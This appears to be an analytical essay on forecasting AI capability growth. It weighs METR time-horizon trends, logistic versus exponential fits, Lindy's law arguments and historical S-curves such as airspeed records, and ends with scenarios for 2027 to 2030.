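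Suppose METR's time horizons double every four months at first and eventually level off at 100 hours. When the best model reaches 10 hours, a pure exponential would be at 11.1 hours. That difference would be too small to detect, since METR's correction in March 2026 moved recent horizons by up to 20%. But horizons would grow from a tenth of the limit to half of it in 3.2 more doubling times, or about 13 months. A forecaster can therefore have no usable evidence of a limit about a year before horizons reach half of it.

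In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) tried to find the bend anyway by fitting a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. METR had reported that such a fit puts the midpoint far in the future, but this one put it on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of a little under two hours, so the fit implied a ceiling of between three and four hours.

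In May 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. METR had made its tasks longer in the meantime, but that change had raised its estimate for GPT-5 by only a little over half, far too little to explain the difference.

Ge and colleagues' forecast missed partly because they fitted their curve by minimizing squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR works with its logarithm. An estimate that is off by half is wrong by two minutes for GPT-4, whose horizon is about four minutes, and by more than an hour for GPT-5. Once squared, the GPT-5 error counts over a thousand times as much, so a handful of recent models determined where the curve bent. By squared error, the logistic curve fitted the existing data twelve times as well as METR's exponential, but its forecast was worse. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison wasn't fair to METR, because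 the two fits minimize different errors.

They also proposed a more interesting model, which multiplies the ability of the pretrained network by a factor for reasoning and gives each its own logistic curve. Pretraining passes its midpoint in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so the early misses of the simple curve don't count against it. But METR's update of November 2026 shows no levelling off either. (METR's original exponential, with its doubling every seven months, was too slow as well.)

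The model's mathematics is useful even though its dates look wrong. Ge and colleagues prove that multiplying several logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints produces growth that is exponential at first, slows as one component after another flattens, and stops after the last. Further growth requires new components. They write that whether another improvement as large as reasoning will arrive is a question for people who know the field, and that they didn't intend a rigorous forecast. The later conference version has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

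In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gave the Wharton paper first place in a mock hall of fame of people who saw S-curves, or sigmoids, too early. Second place went to official forecasts of solar power, which kept expecting growth to level off, and third to United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to steady. His examples show that people often predict a leveling-off too early, but they can't be used to estimate how frequently, because he left out trends that did stop. For example, processor clock speeds rose for decades and then stalled in the 2000s, but a timely prediction of that stall wouldn't qualify for his list.

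Whether a trend looks straight or curved can also depend on the unit of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

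GPT-4 was near the start of this easy stretch, and the best models had left it by early 2025. When progress is measured by difficulty, METR's graph seems to understate the progress since then relative to earlier progress. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But extending the line to tasks that take several months also assumes that difficulty keeps rising with the logarithm of time at that length, and nobody yet has enough such tasks to check this.

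### One curve after another

The airspeed record is an example of a finished series of S-curves. The first official record, in 1906, was 41 km/h. By April 1939 a piston-engined aircraft had reached 755 km/h, and no other piston aircraft beat that for thirty years. The piston record is now 855 km/h, a gain of 13% in almost eight decades. A jet set a new overall record of 976 km/h in 1945, and by 1965 jets had reached 3,332 km/h. The American SR-71 added 6% to that in 1976, and its record still stands.

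Someone who called piston aircraft mature in 1939 was right about piston engines, but new engines made aircraft more than four times as fast within 37 years. A forecaster who concluded from this in 1965 that another new engine was coming would have been wrong for the next sixty years. Faster engines existed but had no buyer. A rocket plane flew at 7,274 km/h in 1967, though the jet record doesn't include it. Alexander argues that, without the graph, a good engineer could have worked out how fast the last engines could go, and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay for their successor.

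In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), Clayton Christensen found that even engineers at disk-drive makers disagreed about where a technology's limit was. Some firms decided that the usual recording heads, made of ferrite, were near their limit and moved early to a newer type. Hitachi and Fujitsu kept refining ferrite heads and got much better performance from them. A firm whose progress slowed could easily mistake the limit of its own efforts for the limit of the technology. The same mistake is possible with reinforcement learning, where the highest achievable performance depends on the training recipe.

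### Lindy's law

Alexander instead proposes that people who don't understand what drives a trend should fall back on Lindy's law and expect the trend to last about as long as it already has. He gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing the time of its last eruption. An eruption in the next hour is likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, but would be an incredible coincidence if it was 100,000 years ago.

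The reasoning behind this is short. Suppose we come across a trend at a random moment of its life, so that the share of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A trend of age t will end within s years only if more than t/(t + s) of its life is over, so

$$P(\text{ends within } s \text{ years}) = 1 - \frac{t}{t+s} = \frac{s}{t+s}$$

A trend that began seven years ago has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years. Alexander gives this figure for AI progress since 2019. Other starting dates give very different probabilities.

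| Start | Age in 2026 | Ends within two years | Ends within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913, Markov's counts | 113 years | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 1948, Shannon's theory | 78 years | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 2003, Bengio's network | 23 years | 8% | 15% |
| 2017, the Transformer | 9 years | 18% | 31% |
| 2019, deliberate scaling | 7 years | 22% | 36% |
| 2024, training to reason | 2 years | 50% | 67% |

The exact wording of the law matters too. Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but in the formula behind his 22%, seven years is the median. The average is infinite, because a few trends last enormously long. An appendix to *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from other civilizations might last, starts from the average instead. If the average remaining life is a times the present age, lifetimes must follow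 a power law, and the chance of lasting another s years is

$$\left(\frac{t}{t+s}\right)^{1+1/a}$$

With a = 1 the exponent is 2, and the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years rises from 22% to 40%. Both versions are reasonable readings of "about as long again", so a forecaster shouldn't take the 22% very seriously.

### Why a long history can point either way

Under Lindy's law, the longer a technique has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. If the technique behind language models dates from 1948, it has a 97.5% chance of lasting another two years, compared with 50% if it dates from 2024. People usually call language models old to argue that they have little room left to improve, but the 1948 date they favor also gives the technique the better chance of lasting.

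The maturity reading assumes instead that techniques age as people do. If the yearly risk that a technique ends starts near zero and rises by 0.08 percentage points each year, a two-year-old technique has a 0.5% chance of ending within two years, a seven-year-old one has a 1.3% chance, and a 78-year-old one has a chance of about 12%. The oldest technique is therefore the most likely to end soon, whereas under Lindy's law it was the least likely.

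Lindy's law has had two opposite meanings. It is named after a New York delicatessen where comedians met. In the original 1964 version, each comedian had a fixed supply of material, so a weekly television show would soon use it up. In 1982 the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot reversed the law, so that a long run of past appearances predicted a long run of future ones. The dispute about training text has a similar split, and the original version applies if models depend on a fixed stock of human writing, because each year of fast growth then brings the end of that growth closer.

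Real lifetimes follow several patterns. According to *Emergent lifetime distribution from complex network systems aging* (2023), engineers treat light bulbs as having a constant risk of failure, so an old bulb is as good as a new one, while machines and people face rising risks. In *A Universal Lifetime Distribution for Multi-Species Systems* (2015), the lifetimes of Japanese firms that went bankrupt in 1997 fit a constant risk, films in theaters become more likely to close the longer they run, and the lengths of topic sequences roughly follow a power law, as Lindy's law requires. These cases don't show which pattern fits a computing technique, and age means something different under each.

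The forecaster also has to decide whether to predict the end of a technique's use or the end of its improvement. The 97.5% is the estimated chance that people will still be predicting text in 2028, which hardly anyone doubts. It doesn't measure how fast the predictions will improve. Piston aircraft still fly, long after they stopped getting much faster, and n-gram models still help to speed up large language models. Text prediction also hasn't improved at a steady rate since 1948, so there is no 78-year growth trend to extend.

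The growth that matters for the forecast is much younger. On Epoch AI's index, the present pace dates from April 2024, so the simple formula gives it about a 44% chance of changing within two years. The last change was a speed-up, and the formula doesn't predict whether the next one will be a speed-up or a slowdown.

### What age leaves out

The usual objection to applying Lindy's law here is that the law suits things that don't wear out, such as books and ideas, while a trend may be using up a resource it needs. A car that has gone 400 kilometers on one tank of fuel is unlikely to go another 400. AI's growth depends on training text, chip factories and investors' money, and forecasters have rough estimates of how much of each remains.

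These estimates change the expected timing of the risk as well as its size. Under Lindy's law, the risk to a seven-year-old trend is highest now, at about 14% a year, and falls to 9% by 2030. The evidence about inputs suggests that the risk will rise instead, because companies have already paid for much of the computing power that will arrive in 2027, and Redwood Research expected the squeeze on chips around 2029. Someone who accepts that evidence should put less than 22% on a break in the next two years and more weight on the two after that. Alexander would probably agree, since he recommends Lindy's law only for trends that a forecaster doesn't understand at all, and he says forecasters understand parts of this one.

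The assumption that people observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. They write about trends when they are spectacular, and fads get the most attention near their peak. If interest in AI follows its growth rate, people are asking how long the trend will last at an unusual time. That would make the formula too optimistic, though nobody can say by how much.

The choice of start date is the most serious problem, because people choose it after seeing what happened, and a forecaster who wants a particular answer can nearly always find a date that gives it. Alexander mentions GPT-1, which he places in 2017, but settles on 2019, a date he calls somewhat arbitrary. Choosing 2019 over 2017 makes little difference, but choosing 2024 more than doubles the risk.

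Choosing past cases for comparison raises the same difficulty. One person compares language models to solar power, another to airspeed, and each can explain why the other's example doesn't count. Forecasters call this reference class tennis. A LessWrong post, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, rejects the idea that METR's trend in task length leads to artificial general intelligence, but its author is least certain of the objection that depends on such comparisons. He also argues that people who expect AI to become capable of long tasks all at once claim an insight into deep learning that no one has. That is fair, but a confident forecast of a plateau would need the same insight.

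The best comparisons share a cause with the case at hand, though each fits only part of the forecast. Solar power is a good comparison for costs that fall as an industry makes more of a product, but making more panels doesn't require finding more sunlight. Airspeed is a good comparison for a technology whose users stopped wanting more, which is the future Raffel described. N-gram models are the most similar to large language models in what they do, but the main cause of their plateau doesn't apply to neural networks.

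### How soon could something replace language models?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also from May 2026, Alexander argues that even if powerful AI requires a new paradigm, that paradigm may not take long to arrive. People who consider language models a dead end often conclude instead that powerful AI must be far away. The Transformer is nine years old, so Lindy's law gives an even chance of an equally important invention within nine years. The chance reaches 25% after a third of the technique's current age, which is three years for the Transformer. For an invention as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it reaches 25% within about five years.

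He expects the real wait to be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and AI will soon help them. He admits the easiest discoveries may be gone, but thinks a growing number of researchers usually makes up for this. He also expects little delay between invention and use. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, but developers spent most of that time building larger models, and the computers for the next paradigm already exist.

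The argument works well against anyone who treats "we need a new paradigm" as proof that there is plenty of time, but it is much weaker as an estimate of when the next paradigm will arrive. His list of landmarks has a gap from 1967 to 2010, and someone who applied the same rule in 1977 would have expected the next landmark by about 1987. An invention as important as the Transformer also might not fix what language models lack. If they need a way to keep learning after release, a major new method for generating video would count as a paradigm but wouldn't solve that problem.

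Alexander adds that once scaling stops working, laboratories will try the alternatives they already have, and progress will resume after a few months of confusion. But when researchers recognized around 2000 that n-grams had plateaued, Bengio's group already had a working neural network, and neural networks still took more than a decade to displace n-grams. The main obstacle then was a lack of computing power, which is now abundant, so the next change could well be faster. However, today's chips, software and training recipes suit Transformers, and a method that needs different ones would have to wait until they were developed.

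If a successor to language models arrived in 2029, AI as a whole might keep improving without a pause, even if language models had already been mature in 2026. In that case, people who had correctly judged language models to be mature would have been wrong to dismiss the danger of rapid progress for that reason.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Age alone can't decide between the two readings, but a forecaster can still work out what each implies.

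| | Language models are mature | Language models are at an early stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Horizons level off after a few more doublings | Horizons keep growing three- to tenfold a year |
| Cost | Existing abilities get cheaper, while new records cost more until companies stop paying for them | New records also cost more, but earn enough to pay for the next round until chips or power run short |
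| New methods | The largest gains come from replacing language models | The largest gains come from training and using them better |
| Time to prepare | Several years to adapt to roughly known abilities, unless a successor arrives | Perhaps one to three years before models do work that now seems out of reach |

Forecasts of exponential growth and of a plateau are close for the next year. METR's rough figure for the best models of late 2026 is a time horizon of one working week. If horizons grow tenfold a year without limit, they will reach ten weeks in late 2027 and a hundred weeks, about two working years, in late 2028. If growth starts at the same rate but follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of ten weeks, they will reach about five weeks in late 2027 and nine in late 2028. The forecasts differ by a factor of two after one year, which is hard to detect for tasks this long, and by a factor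 of eleven after two. If horizons went back to doubling every seven months, they would reach about eleven weeks in late 2028, which would be hard to distinguish from the plateau.

The cost forecasts are also hard to tell apart, since both include falling prices for existing abilities and rising prices for new ones. They differ on what customers will do. If the technique is mature, buyers will be satisfied with cheaper models, so companies will cut spending on the largest training runs, and a research budget is better spent on alternatives such as LeCun's. If it is early, a company that moves its best people to alternatives will fall behind competitors who keep improving reinforcement learning.

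Published forecasts vary widely. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Bio Anchors* compared the expected growth in computing power with estimates of how much the human brain uses. It gave a median date of around 2052 for when it would be feasible to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but different assumptions moved that date by several decades. In October 2025 Karpathy expected artificial general intelligence in about ten years. *METR Time Horizons* gave a median of three years in early 2026, despite forecasting a slowdown. By November, Eli Lifland expected an AI that could take over AI research in 2027. People who expect such AI only in the 2030s or later may still expect fast progress until 2030, so some of this disagreement is about definitions and how hard the last few tasks will be.

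Even people close to the data have recently made short-term forecasts that were too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member revisited the 2026 predictions she had made on January 14. After a month, the ones about software engineering already seemed far too conservative to her. Her experience is a reason to expect more progress in 2027 than feels natural, but it is a poor guide to 2030 because the limits on chips and money that could slow progress hadn't taken effect when she wrote.

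When METR first published its graph, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, wrote that progress will continue or speed up if AI can do AI research by 2030, and will slow if it can't. This fits what forecasters know about inputs better than any formula based on a technique's age. It also means that a slowdown around 2030 would not show that language models had reached their limit in 2026, since a shortage of chips could slow progress even if better methods existed but lacked the computing power they needed.

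For someone who has to prepare, the two readings differ less than they seem to. Even under the maturity reading, there is about a one-in-four chance, by Alexander's estimate, that a successor arrives within three years. A school system or regulator that needs five years to change can't safely wait to find out which reading is right, though a company deciding whether to buy more expensive models next year can wait.

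Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who are skeptical of forecasts of rapid change, warned in 2024 that a trend line gives no sign that it is about to level off. Processor makers stopped raising clock speeds when doing so became too costly and no longer improved overall performance much, and airlines came to care more about saving fuel than about flying faster. In both cases growth stopped because companies decided that further gains weren't worth the money. They thought that language models might have a couple of tenfold increases in scale left, or that scaling might already be over, depending on a business decision that no one could predict from the graph.
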